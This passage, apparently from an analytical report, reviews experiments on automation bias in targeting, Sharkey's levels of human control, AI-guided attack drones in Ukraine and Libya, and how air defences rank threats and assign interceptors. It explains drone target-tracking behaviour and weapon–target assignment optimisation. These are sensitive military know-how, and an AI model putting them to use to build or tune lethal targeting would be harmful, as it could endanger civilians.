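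The robot's humanlike appearance mattered little. When an inert machine disagreed with online participants by text box, a format closer to that of targeting software, they still changed their answers 65 per cent of the time. They were more willing to change "enemy" to "civilian" than the reverse, which suggests some reluctance to kill on a machine's advice.

Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble military procedures and that future studies should include people with relevant expertise. Participants also had only their memory of a brief glimpse to rely on, because the photograph contained no clue to the answer when it reappeared. An analyst who can open another image or ask for a second drone pass has a better basis for rejecting the machine's choice. The results therefore apply best to reviewers who have little evidence apart from the machine's assessment.

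### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid more than its reliability justifies. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject an aid's advice despite evidence that it is reliable. Researchers usually measure them by sorting people's responses like this:

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
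| Advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |
| Advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |

Automation bias can also cause errors of omission, when someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning. The Central Command staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence would be an example. Experiments in which the machine always gives an answer cannot measure these errors.

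*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from features such as wing shape. After five practice rounds they completed ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. After giving an initial answer, they received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. Some recommendations came from an AI and others from a human analyst. The instructions described each adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. Control rounds had no advice and no second answer.

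Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The rate after AI advice depended on a person's background in AI, measured by knowledge, familiarity and experience. It was 20 per cent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. In their view, novices are somewhat averse to AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and experts rely on it about the right amount.

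The switching rates alone don't establish this. The experts switched even less often than the supposedly averse novices, so by that measure they were the most averse group. Switching can also be sensible, because participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser. Better evidence is that, among participants who did poorly in practice, the proportion of switches that corrected a mistake rose with their background in AI, from about half to nearly 70 per cent.

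### The same test at West Point

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer.

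Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Only about half the rounds contained wrong advice. In those rounds, the rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public, after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the young civilians switched at nearly the same rate for both.

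The reported rates of algorithm aversion were much higher, at 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public, but these figures are probably misleading. The researchers say they counted only advice that contradicted a person's first answer, but the cadets' total of 516 rounds is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice. The count therefore seems to include cadets who rejected no advice, because their first answer was already right and they kept it when the AI agreed.

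The finding on wrong advice is better supported. Cadets got 77 per cent of their practice answers right, compared with 52 per cent for the public, so they probably started with more correct answers that wrong advice could change, yet it changed fewer of them. It is uncertain whether their training explains this, because West Point selects its students and the public took the test in 2022, when fewer people had used AI tools. The cadets were also future officers answering a survey for a tiny amount of course credit, with no commander waiting for a decision. The experiment did not test how people behave after months of approving mostly correct proposals.

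### Time pressure and military advisers

Reviewers in war may have less time and more at stake than cadets in an experiment. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) asked 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy to act as drone operators. They had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without an AI recommendation. Some cases were clear, while in others an attack could harm civilians but holding fire could endanger allied troops.

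The participants attacked in 96 per cent of the cases where an attack was clearly justified, 2 per cent of those where it was clearly wrong and 60 per cent of the difficult ones. The researchers reported no effect of either the deadline or the AI on how often participants attacked, although they had predicted that time pressure would make people rely more on the AI. Participants also rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100. The average was 75 without AI and 69 with it, and it was also slightly lower under the shorter deadline. Feeling less responsible for a decision is concerning, but it isn't evidence that someone has stopped making the decision.

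An earlier experiment by the same group, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, did find that cadets' decisions to attack shifted with the advice of an "aggressive" or "conservative" AI.

Salatino and colleagues summarise two civilian studies that give more direct evidence about deadlines. Tatasciore and Loft asked people to accept or reject a program's choice of uncrewed vehicle for each mission. Participants given 12 seconds caught fewer of the program's mistakes than those given 25. Rieger and Manzey gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. The shorter limit reduced performance with or without an automated aid, so part of the harm from haste does not come from trusting machines.

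The Australian Army Research Centre's *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts* reports experiments in Australia in which participants decided whether to shoot, with or without software that interpreted what they saw. The software made no significant difference in either direction in fairly simple situations where participants trusted their own eyes. This is compatible with the robot experiments, in which the least confident people gave in most. A soldier looking at a rocket launcher may well disregard a bad recommendation, but someone judging whether a man belongs to an armed group is more like the students in the robot experiments.

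People defer to human advisers as well as to machines. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 American cadets work with a robot or human adviser for three months. The cadets then chose how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in a hypothetical war. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 49 per cent of those with a robot changed their answer, as did 48 per cent of those with a human. Of the 30 who changed, 28 did so again when the adviser recommended the opposite. Every cadet received advice, so the study can't show how many would have changed their minds simply because someone asked again. The cadets were also making a moral trade-off, not identifying a target.

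### Whether expertise protects people

A common objection to experiments on students is that professionals would do better. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a test of this by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

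| Experience | Accuracy with correct suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of these cases right, although they had the evidence in front of them, unlike the students with the robot. Radiologists do different work from targeting analysts, and the simulated product was wrong unusually often. Still, the results give reason to doubt that expertise alone will protect a military reviewer from accepting a machine's errors.

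There is less evidence on language models such as the one that reportedly ranks targets in Maven. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed automation bias when a language model gave them wrong diagnostic advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that fluent, confident prose makes bad advice more persuasive, but reports finding no direct test of this.

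### Sharkey's five levels

These experiments are relevant to Sharkey's scale of human control, which he adapted from research on how people supervise machines. He judged each level by whether it gives a person time and reason to deliberate.

| Level | Division of work | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a human chooses | Acceptable if the human really deliberates |
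| 3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a human has limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without a human | Unacceptable |

In Amoroso and Tamburrini's version, a human at the first level "engages with and selects targets". Sharkey's wording, "deliberates", is more demanding, because a person can select a target on a hunch, without deliberating. He also expects the human at this level to have full awareness of the target area and a way to stop the attack.

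At the second level, Sharkey warned, people may just take the top entry on the list. Research on fingerprint examiners provides some support for this. Software gives them a ranked list of possible matches, and they decide which, if any, is correct. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which researchers secretly shuffled the list. Examiners still spent more time on whichever print came first. A commander with a ranked list from Maven could be drawn to the top entry in the same way, and would then be closer to approving the software's choice than to making one.

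Sharkey's case against the third level rests partly on an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings, in which operators redirected Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators who only had to approve them were significantly less accurate. The radiologists' task was similar because they also saw a proposal while they judged. The robot and aircraft experiments test the third level less directly because people answered before they received any advice, which resembles the first level with a second opinion added.

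This evidence does not fully support his verdict on the third level. It shows that approval is a weak safeguard when the machine is wrong, but not how often the machine is wrong. If a program is right 95 per cent of the time and an unaided analyst 80 per cent, an analyst who approves everything the program proposes will make fewer mistakes than one who works alone. That would be a reason to use the program, but it would not show that the analyst had selected any targets.

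None of these experiments properly tests the fourth level, at which the weapon attacks if the operator does nothing. Several shortened the time for a decision, but cadets in the Belgian experiment moved on to the next case when they ran out of time. Sharkey cites the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two allied aircraft during the Iraq war, as evidence of the danger of this level. An experiment could give two groups the same proposals and deadline, but treat no response as "hold fire" for one group and "attack" for the other. Comparing the groups' mistakes would show how much protection requiring a "Go" adds.

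### Making the person judge first

One proposed remedy is to make people reach their own conclusion before they see the machine's. This is a "cognitive forcing function", a feature that makes people stop and think. Holbrook and colleagues cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which such features reduced over-reliance on AI when people planned healthy meals. Another option is to show the machine's advice only when someone asks for it.

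Research on face matching supports the same conclusion. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, performance fell steeply whenever the AI was wrong. The paper questions whether people should see the AI's prediction at the start, but describes the evidence for having them judge first as preliminary.

The robot experiments show a limit to this remedy, because participants judged first and still gave in most of the time when the robot disagreed. Committing to an answer seems unlikely to help much if the answer is little more than a guess. For a system like Lavender, the reviewer would need to read the underlying intelligence and record a conclusion before seeing the score. That would take far longer than 20 seconds, and would help only if the file held evidence independent of the score.

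Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective designs make people check the machine's output independently, and that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are simplistic or hard to follow. They also consider training promising, but their comparison of cadets with civilians did not isolate its effect. A stronger test would randomly assign some cadets to a course on AI errors and then give all the cadets the same wrong advice.

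Making a machine more accurate can make its remaining mistakes harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose one program is wrong in 20 of every 100 proposals and its reviewers catch half the mistakes, leaving ten. A better program is wrong in five, but its reviewers have learned to trust it and catch only one, leaving four. The better program leads to fewer wrongful attacks, but its reviewers contribute much less to deciding who is attacked.

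An armed force could measure what human reviewers contribute by slipping proposals it knows to be wrong into a training exercise and counting how many of those proposals the reviewers reject. It would also need to count the correct proposals they reject, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every mistake.

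## Attack drones in Ukraine and Libya and the operator's command

In the experiments, a person accepted or rejected a machine's opinion, but drone pilots in Ukraine often choose the target themselves. The pilot finds a vehicle on a video feed and marks it, and software then flies the drone into it. Here, selecting a target means giving a command to a weapon, one of the possibilities Gubrud raised in 2015.

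Jamming is the main reason for handing the last part of the flight to software. Both armies jam radio signals heavily along the front, and many radio-controlled drones lose contact with their pilots before they reach a target. A drone that can finish the attack on its own no longer needs that contact.

### Marking a car on a screen

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test, in a field outside Kyiv, of the Lupynis, a small drone made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. A pilot steers it by watching its camera feed. An employee drove an old car along a dirt road, and the pilot selected the car. A red flash on the monitor showed that the drone had locked on. The pilot let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. Its onboard computer can take over for the last 500 metres.

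The company's head of testing said that humans select the target. That is true of this flight under either Pentagon definition, because the pilot both determined that this car was the target and identified it to the weapon. Under American policy, such a drone would count as semi-autonomous even if jamming cut the link a second later.

In some systems, the software may suggest the target first. *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system* describes a drone that attacks other drones and whose guidance reportedly works much like an ordinary attack drone's. The target appears highlighted at up to 2 kilometres, and the operator confirms it by eye and presses a button. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes footage in which an attack drone loses its signal several times, displays a message that it is awaiting target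 confirmation, and locks on about six seconds later.

If the software drew the box, pressing the button is closer to Gubrud's "Go" than to a command. The pilot's contribution then depends on what the picture shows. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a Ukrainian drone unit, said in CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* that trees confuse the software and that it sometimes mistakes glinting puddles for vehicles, so operators double-check automatic locks. A pilot can reject a puddle at a glance but may not have time during the drone's approach to tell a military lorry from a civilian one.

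### When the lock moves to something else

When the pilot selects a car, the drone receives only the part of the image inside a box around it. Tracking software commonly stores that patch, finds the closest match in the next frame, moves the box there and updates the stored patch. It has to keep updating the patch because the car looks larger, and may turn, as the drone approaches. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. If its camera takes 30 frames a second, the software makes 540 comparisons in that time, and the pilot can't check any of them once the link has failed.

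Suppose a pilot marks the middle one of three identical lorries and then loses the link to the drone. The lorries pass behind some trees, and the drone hits the last one. The software may have mistaken the last lorry for the middle one, or its designers may have set it to attack any lorry if it lost the marked one. The two cases could look the same on film, but the software was allowed to replace the pilot's target only in the second. It makes sense to call the first case a tracking error and the second a new selection.

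This distinction becomes less clear when the software has to find a target again after a long gap. Experts interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describe computer vision that can do this automatically. If the software accepts anything it recognises as a lorry, it may hit a different lorry from the one the pilot chose, even though nobody ordered the change. The pilot's individual target has in effect become a target class, any lorry within a small area, as with the scattered tanks that the drones had to search for by type.

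Designers could program the software to stop tracking when the match is poor or the object has been out of sight for more than a second or two. More drones would then miss, so a manufacturer that advertises its hit rate has a reason to set looser limits.

The cause of the switch matters less to the duty to verify, which on Sari's reading applies to the object actually struck. If the pilot had checked that all three lorries belonged to a military column, the check would cover the last one too, but not a civilian lorry that had caught up with the column behind the trees. The 2012 American directive barred some semi-autonomous weapons from selecting new targets after losing contact. To decide whether a drone had broken that rule, an investigator would need to know what the software was trying to match.

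### Operation Spiderweb

In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, the Security Service of Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with small drones it had smuggled nearby in lorries. Accounts differ on whether the operators chose individual aircraft or groups of them.

Vasyl Maliuk, who headed the service, said each operator had a specific target aircraft, according to UNN's *Head of the SSU revealed some details of the "Spiderweb" special operation*. He had made the fuel tanks a priority, and the drones also struck the electronics and the side of the aircraft where a missile hung. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) mentions reports that the planners used museum aircraft to train AI to hit such weak spots. On this account, people chose the aircraft and the kind of place to hit, and any software only had to recognise that place.

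Tan's article in Just Security gives the drones a larger role. It describes operators selecting "target groups" on their screens and drones that could identify and prioritise targets with onboard vision. An operator could then have marked a row of bombers and let the drone pick one. American policy would treat the drone as semi-autonomous on either account, because a particular row of bombers is a discrete group. But if Tan is right, it's possible that nobody chose which bomber a drone destroyed.

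The service's own statement fits Maliuk's version better. The service said, as quoted in Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), that some drones lost their signal, continued with AI along a planned route and detonated at a "specifically designated target". Janes thinks the operators probably steered by hand near the end when they had a signal. A parked bomber is much easier to keep selected than a moving lorry, because its type and position together nearly always identify one aircraft. This method would fail only if the bomber left and another took its place.

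The damage doesn't show which account is right. The service claimed 41 aircraft, while Janes counted 12 destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged. One of the destroyed aircraft was an An-12 transport, although Maliuk described the task as destroying missile carriers. An operator could have been assigned the transport or switched to it, or a drone could have picked it.

### A type of vehicle on a stretch of road

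In Ukraine's attacks on Russian supply routes, the drone has to find more for itself. An officer of the Azov corps explained the method in The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*. Each unit takes a section of road, intelligence staff specify which types of vehicle and cargo to attack, and the unit sends out drones "in hunting mode". These include the Hornet, an American-made fixed-wing drone.

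According to the officer, the AI can recognise a type of target and attack it without the operator, which lets a unit launch several drones at once. But the unit's policy requires the operator to make the final decision. An operator who follows that policy selects an individual lorry. If the drone instead attacks without the operator, people have selected only a type of vehicle and a stretch of road, much as a Harpy's crew selects a model of radar and a search area.

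The policy works only while the operator can see what the drone sees. The unit uses the Starlink satellite network, among other systems, to keep the operator connected to the drone. If the connection fails before the drone finds a lorry, the drone must either abandon the attack or carry it out without the operator's decision. The officer did not say which it does.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence described a similar sequence in June 2026. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026), an operator flies the drone to a designated grid area, where onboard software takes over. The software looks for military equipment, puts a tracking marker on a target it recognises as valid and guides the drone into a dive. The description does not mention anyone approving the marked target.

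Russian crews have responded by painting lorries with zebra-like stripes, which experts think are meant to confuse software trained on ordinary vehicles. The stripes might defeat a drone that has to recognise a lorry by type. They would probably do little once a pilot has locked the drone onto a striped lorry, because the software then only has to find the same stripes in the next frame.

### The V2U and the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

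Russia's V2U drone can "autonomously search and select targets" using AI, according to Ukrainian military intelligence (Interfax-Ukraine, *Defense intelligence publishes data on new Russian strike UAV with AI*, 2025). It probably navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored pictures of the ground. If it does find and attack targets without a link to its operators, the operators select an area and perhaps some types of target before launch, and the drone selects the individual targets.

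The V2U also carries a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, which lets an operator fly it by video. Its design alone therefore isn't enough to determine who chose the target of a particular attack. The Ukrainian drone expert Serhii Beskrestnov said that seven V2Us struck the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025, and that the drones had apparently detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market and selected them as targets. But an operator could have selected those targets over the mobile network.

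Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) describes the attack and gives two possible explanations for it, if the targets were civilian and the drones found them on their own. The software may have been unable to tell civilian vehicles from military ones, or its programmers may have told it to attack civilian vehicles because both armies use them. In both cases the drones would have selected the individual vehicles, but in the second, people would have chosen civilian vehicles as a type of target.

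The evidence that no operator was involved is stronger for an attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians. About six Russian drones of another model, the Molniya, flew towards a petrol station without transmitting any radio signals. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas to reach an operator. Ukrainian specialists read the unencrypted computer from the drone that struck the city and said its code showed what kinds of target it had been trained to attack. They believe that operators sent the drone to the petrol station and that it chose what to hit there, probably the propane tanks. It missed and hit the wall of a block of flats.

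Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* describes the operators as sending the drone to an area without designating a target. Someone could object that they designated the petrol station, since a facility can be a single target, and that the drone chose only where to strike it. The Spiderweb drones also reportedly aimed at fuel tanks, and we wouldn't say they selected a new target by aiming at one part of a bomber.

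Whether people selected the petrol station as the target depends on what the Molniya would have done if it had seen propane tanks elsewhere. If it could attack only tanks at that station, people had selected the facility and the drone had chosen a point within it. If it could attack any propane tanks along the way, the station was only where the operators expected it to find some. A list of the objects its software recognises can't settle this without the rules on where it may attack them.

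### The Kargu-2 in Libya

A drone may have chosen its own targets earlier, in Libya's civil war. A 2021 United Nations report to the Security Council described the possible use of autonomous weapons there, including the Kargu-2, a small attack drone made by the Turkish company STM. According to Just Security, the Libyan government's side used the Kargu-2 in 2020 to identify supply convoys and retreating enemy forces and attack them without a data link between operator and drone. Some analysts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous. STM disputes this and says that a human operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes in full.

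The missing data link doesn't show who selected the targets. An operator could have selected a lorry by marking it before the link ended, as the pilot outside Kyiv did with the car. The operator could also have sent the drone to a road to attack any lorry it recognised, in which case the drone selected the lorry.

STM's reply doesn't settle the matter either, because it concerns how crews are supposed to use the drone, and a crew may have used it differently. Proof that the Kargu-2 could search for targets by itself would not prove that anyone had switched that function on. An investigator would need the drone's settings, a record of the flight or the crew's testimony. Specialists in Zaporizhzhia at least had the computer to examine, but no comparable evidence from Libya appears to be public.

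### One drone under three labels

Anduril's Altius could fall under any of three American labels, depending on its settings and the crew's orders. Armed forces reportedly use it as a semi-autonomous weapon. Anduril has marketed it with an "operator on the loop", which corresponds to the second row of the table.

| Setting or order | What happens if the operator does nothing | American label |
|---|---|---|
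| The operator must approve each attack | No attack | Semi-autonomous |
| The operator supervises and can abort | The drone attacks | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| No operator watches | The drone attacks | Autonomous |

Changing only what the software does when nobody answers could turn the first row into the second. The airframe, camera and computer would stay the same. Officially, the label is still based on the strictest mode the department intends to use.

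The number of drones per operator also affects how long the operator has to examine each target. Anduril describes teams of autonomous systems under a single person's command. If ten drones each found a target and the operator had one minute to respond to them all, the operator would have an average of six seconds for each. The drones would still be semi-autonomous if they waited for approval.

An inspector can't easily tell from the outside of a drone which setting its crew used. Hindustan Times points out that an agreement banning drones that choose their own targets, but allowing drones that finish an attack on a marked target, would need evidence from the software. Investigators might get that evidence only from wreckage after an attack, and encryption could keep them from reading it.

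### How often the drones hit, and who approves

By 2025, Ukrainian troops had software that locked a drone onto a target and flew it the last few hundred metres, according to BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*. The website Trench Art dates the software's large-scale use to 2025 on short-range attack drones and 2026 on longer-range ones. Most figures on its use and success come from people who make, buy or use the drones.

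| Figure | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| Autonomous navigation raises success from about 10–20% to 70–80% | CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* |
| A guidance module raises hit rates two to five times | The Fourth Law, which sells the module |
| Successful strikes with AI guidance rose tenfold between January and September 2026 | Ukraine's Ministry of Defence |
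| More than 70 AI and computer-vision systems are in use for strikes | Ukraine's Ministry of Defence |
| More than 10,000 Hornets used against targets inside Russia in three months, most strikes with AI guidance and targeting | An unnamed defence source |
| Russia used as many as 30 to 50 V2Us a day in May 2025 | Beskrestnov |

The Hornet figure comes from *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) and works out at about 110 drones a day. The ministry gave no starting number for its tenfold increase, so the rise could have been from 100 strikes a month or from 1,000. CSIS, a Washington think tank, says the precision behind its own figure is not very high, because Ukrainian forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius" rather than at an exact point.

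Neither these figures nor the September tests by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence show how often a drone hit the object its operator had marked rather than something near it. The ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes how drones from seven companies had to fly 2 kilometres, lock onto a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of the seven passed by hitting it in at least two of three attempts. A drone that hits half the time would have an even chance of passing. The ministry mentions no second vehicle that a drone could have switched its lock to. Adding one of the same model, and having both pass behind trees, would test whether a drone stays with the vehicle its pilot chose.

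The ministry said in September that "a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike". This is true when a pilot marks a car and lets go of the stick. But the drones the ministry described in June find a vehicle inside a grid area, so for them the statement is true only if the decision to strike includes sending a drone to look for a vehicle.

Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were also testing AI in Russian-occupied Crimea that selects targets independently, Meduza reported. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that drones might designate targets on their own some years from now. He argued that Ukraine would lose if Russia let machines decide in microseconds while Ukraine waited minutes or hours for people. That is an argument for finding and approving targets faster, but it is stronger for some attacks than for others. A lorry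 may leave the road before anyone approves the strike, while a parked bomber or a petrol station will usually still be there.

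## Ship and air defences that rank incoming threats

An incoming missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last 3 kilometres in ten seconds, which is too little time for anyone to study a picture and press a button. Armed forces therefore let machines select targets in self-defence.

Three American systems are the usual examples. Phalanx, the gun that Britain cited in Geneva, defends a ship at close range. Aegis connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles. Patriot is a land-based battery of missile launchers with its own radar and control station. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that all three can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person pulling the trigger for each shot.

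### How a track becomes a threat

A radar records an object as a series of positions, called a track. A computer uses the track to work out the object's course, speed and height. Software or a person then has to infer what the object is.

Phalanx applies the simplest test. Its computer looks for objects that are approaching at speeds within a set range and could hit the ship. It does not itself check whether they are friendly, so the crew has to hold fire when friendly aircraft are near.

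Patriot compares a track with stored flight profiles. Aegis can follow more than 100 tracks at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). Its operators control it partly through "doctrine statements". *Fire Control Systems*, a training text for American sailors, describes these as rules that set automatic actions for targets meeting specific conditions. An operator might write one for any unidentified object flying towards the ship at more than 500 knots. The operator then has chosen a class of targets before any of them appears, as a Harpy's crew does when it loads radar signatures.

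Patriot and Aegis crews also use friend-or-foe signals. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a British inquiry, explains how they work. A ground station, ship or aircraft sends a signal, and equipment on the aircraft being identified replies. Some modes are encrypted, so a correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly. Civilian air traffic controllers also use the unencrypted modes. The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because its equipment may be broken or switched off. A crew that treats an aircraft as hostile because it didn't reply is presuming its allegiance.

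These defences therefore designate targets by behaviour, presumed allegiance and urgency, meaning the time left before an object reaches what it threatens. Urgency could only determine which car to attack first in the convoy example, but in air defence it can also determine whether something is a target at all. A crew may watch an unidentified aircraft 100 kilometres away but fire at it when it comes within 15 kilometres, even if nobody has learned anything else about it. People also have the least time to check the most urgent objects.

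### Modes, zones and vetoes

Operators exert much of their control by choosing settings beforehand. In a manual mode, the operator picks a track and orders the attack. John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes two modes on Patriot that are more automated. In semi-automatic mode, the computer helps to classify and engage targets, but the battery cannot fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, the battery fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

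Commanders also designate targets by combining location with behaviour. They choose areas for Patriot to defend, and they can publish routes for friendly aircraft returning to base. A missile heading for a defended area becomes a target partly because of its destination, while an aircraft on an approved route is more likely to be friendly.

Crews can also keep a weapon in automatic mode but prevent it from firing. In July 1988, one Phalanx gun on the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was in automatic mode with "hold fire" switched on. Patriot crews can do something similar by putting their launchers on standby.

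Hawley thought Patriot's automatic mode gave operators too few chances to influence an attack. Engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among airliners and friendly jets, where the computer is more likely to misclassify something. The army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which flew too fast for people to handle each step.

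An operator with a veto also has to be paying attention when it is needed. A general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thought that people were very poor at supervising a machine that seldom requires intervention, and that an automated system with a badly trained crew was in practice fully automated.

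### Ranking the threats

When several threats approach at once, a crew or its software first ranks them, partly by how soon each will arrive and how much harm it would do. These criteria can conflict. A missile 60 kilometres away flying at 1,000 metres a second will arrive in one minute, while one 30 kilometres away flying at 250 metres a second will take two. If the faster missile is heading for empty sea and the slower one for an aircraft carrier, the interceptor should go to the slower one, even though it will arrive later.

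Patriot crews made this kind of choice during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They engaged nine ballistic missiles, and another six were "not fired at, based on the predicted impact area", a military spokesperson said in Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Leaving a missile alone saves an interceptor for one that matters more. It also leaves anyone living where the missile lands unprotected, so ranking the targets amounts to ranking the people and things to defend.

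### Assigning the interceptors

A ranking does not settle how many interceptors to fire at each threat. Since any of them may miss, a crew might do better to fire two at the most dangerous missile and none at the next. The textbook version of this choice is the weapon–target assignment problem:

minimise Σᵢ Vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^(xᵢⱼ)

- i is a target, here an incoming threat, and j is a type of weapon.
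- Vᵢ is the value of target i, meaning the harm it would do if it got through.
- pᵢⱼ is the chance that one shot from weapon j destroys target i.
- xᵢⱼ is the number of shots from weapon j at target i. It must be a whole number, and the shots from each weapon cannot exceed its supply.
- Π means multiplying the results for all the weapons, and Σ means adding up the results for all the targets.

1 − pᵢⱼ is the chance that one shot misses. Raising it to the power xᵢⱼ gives the chance that all the shots from that weapon miss, assuming one miss doesn't make another more likely. Multiplying across the weapons gives the chance that the threat survives everything fired at it. The sum is the harm the defender should expect on average.

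Suppose a ship has two interceptors and faces three threats, and each shot has a 0.7 chance of hitting. Firing one interceptor at a threat reduces the expected harm to 0.3 of that threat's value, and firing both at it reduces the expected harm to 0.09.

| Values of the threats | One shot at each of the top two | Both shots at the first |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 6 and 5 | 3 + 1.8 + 5 = **9.8** | 0.9 + 6 + 5 = **11.9** |
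| 10, 2 and 1 | 3 + 0.6 + 1 = **4.6** | 0.9 + 2 + 1 = **3.9** |

The ranking is the same in both rows, but it is better to split the shots in the first row and to fire both at the top threat in the second. A second shot at the top threat removes another 2.1 of expected harm. A first shot at the second threat removes 0.7 times its value, which is 4.2 in the first row and 1.4 in the second. The two choices are equally good when the second threat has a value of 3.

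The result also depends on how much time the crew has. If they can fire one interceptor and see whether it hits before aiming the other, the expected harm in the second row falls from 3.9 to about 2.9, because in seven cases out of ten the first shot destroys the top threat and leaves the second interceptor for the next threat. In a more urgent attack, the crew may have to commit both at once.

When all the interceptors are alike, a computer can find the best plan by assigning each shot in turn to the threat where it most reduces the expected harm. This method can fail when the interceptors differ. Suppose two threats would cause 10 and 8 units of harm. Interceptor A has a 0.9 chance of stopping the first and a 0.8 chance of stopping the second, while interceptor B has a 0.8 chance against the first but only 0.1 against the second. The method sends A to the first threat, after which B can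 remove only 0.8 units from either one, leaving an expected harm of 8.2. Sending B to the first threat and A to the second would reduce it to 3.6.

Checking every plan avoids this mistake but soon becomes impossible. Twenty different interceptors can be assigned to twenty threats in 20²⁰ ways, or about 100 million billion billion. A computer testing a billion plans a second would need more than three billion years. Better algorithms rule out most plans without testing them, but no known method is guaranteed to be fast in every large case. A defence with seconds to act may therefore use a good plan it can compute in time.

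### Who sets the values

The formula can't recommend anything until each threat has a value. In the example, lowering the second threat's value from 6 to 2 means it is no longer assigned an interceptor, even though the missile's flight hasn't changed. Designers could set these values years in advance, commanders could set them when they list what to defend, or a crew could adjust them during the battle. The rules inside Aegis and Patriot are largely secret, so outsiders can't tell how much each group contributes.

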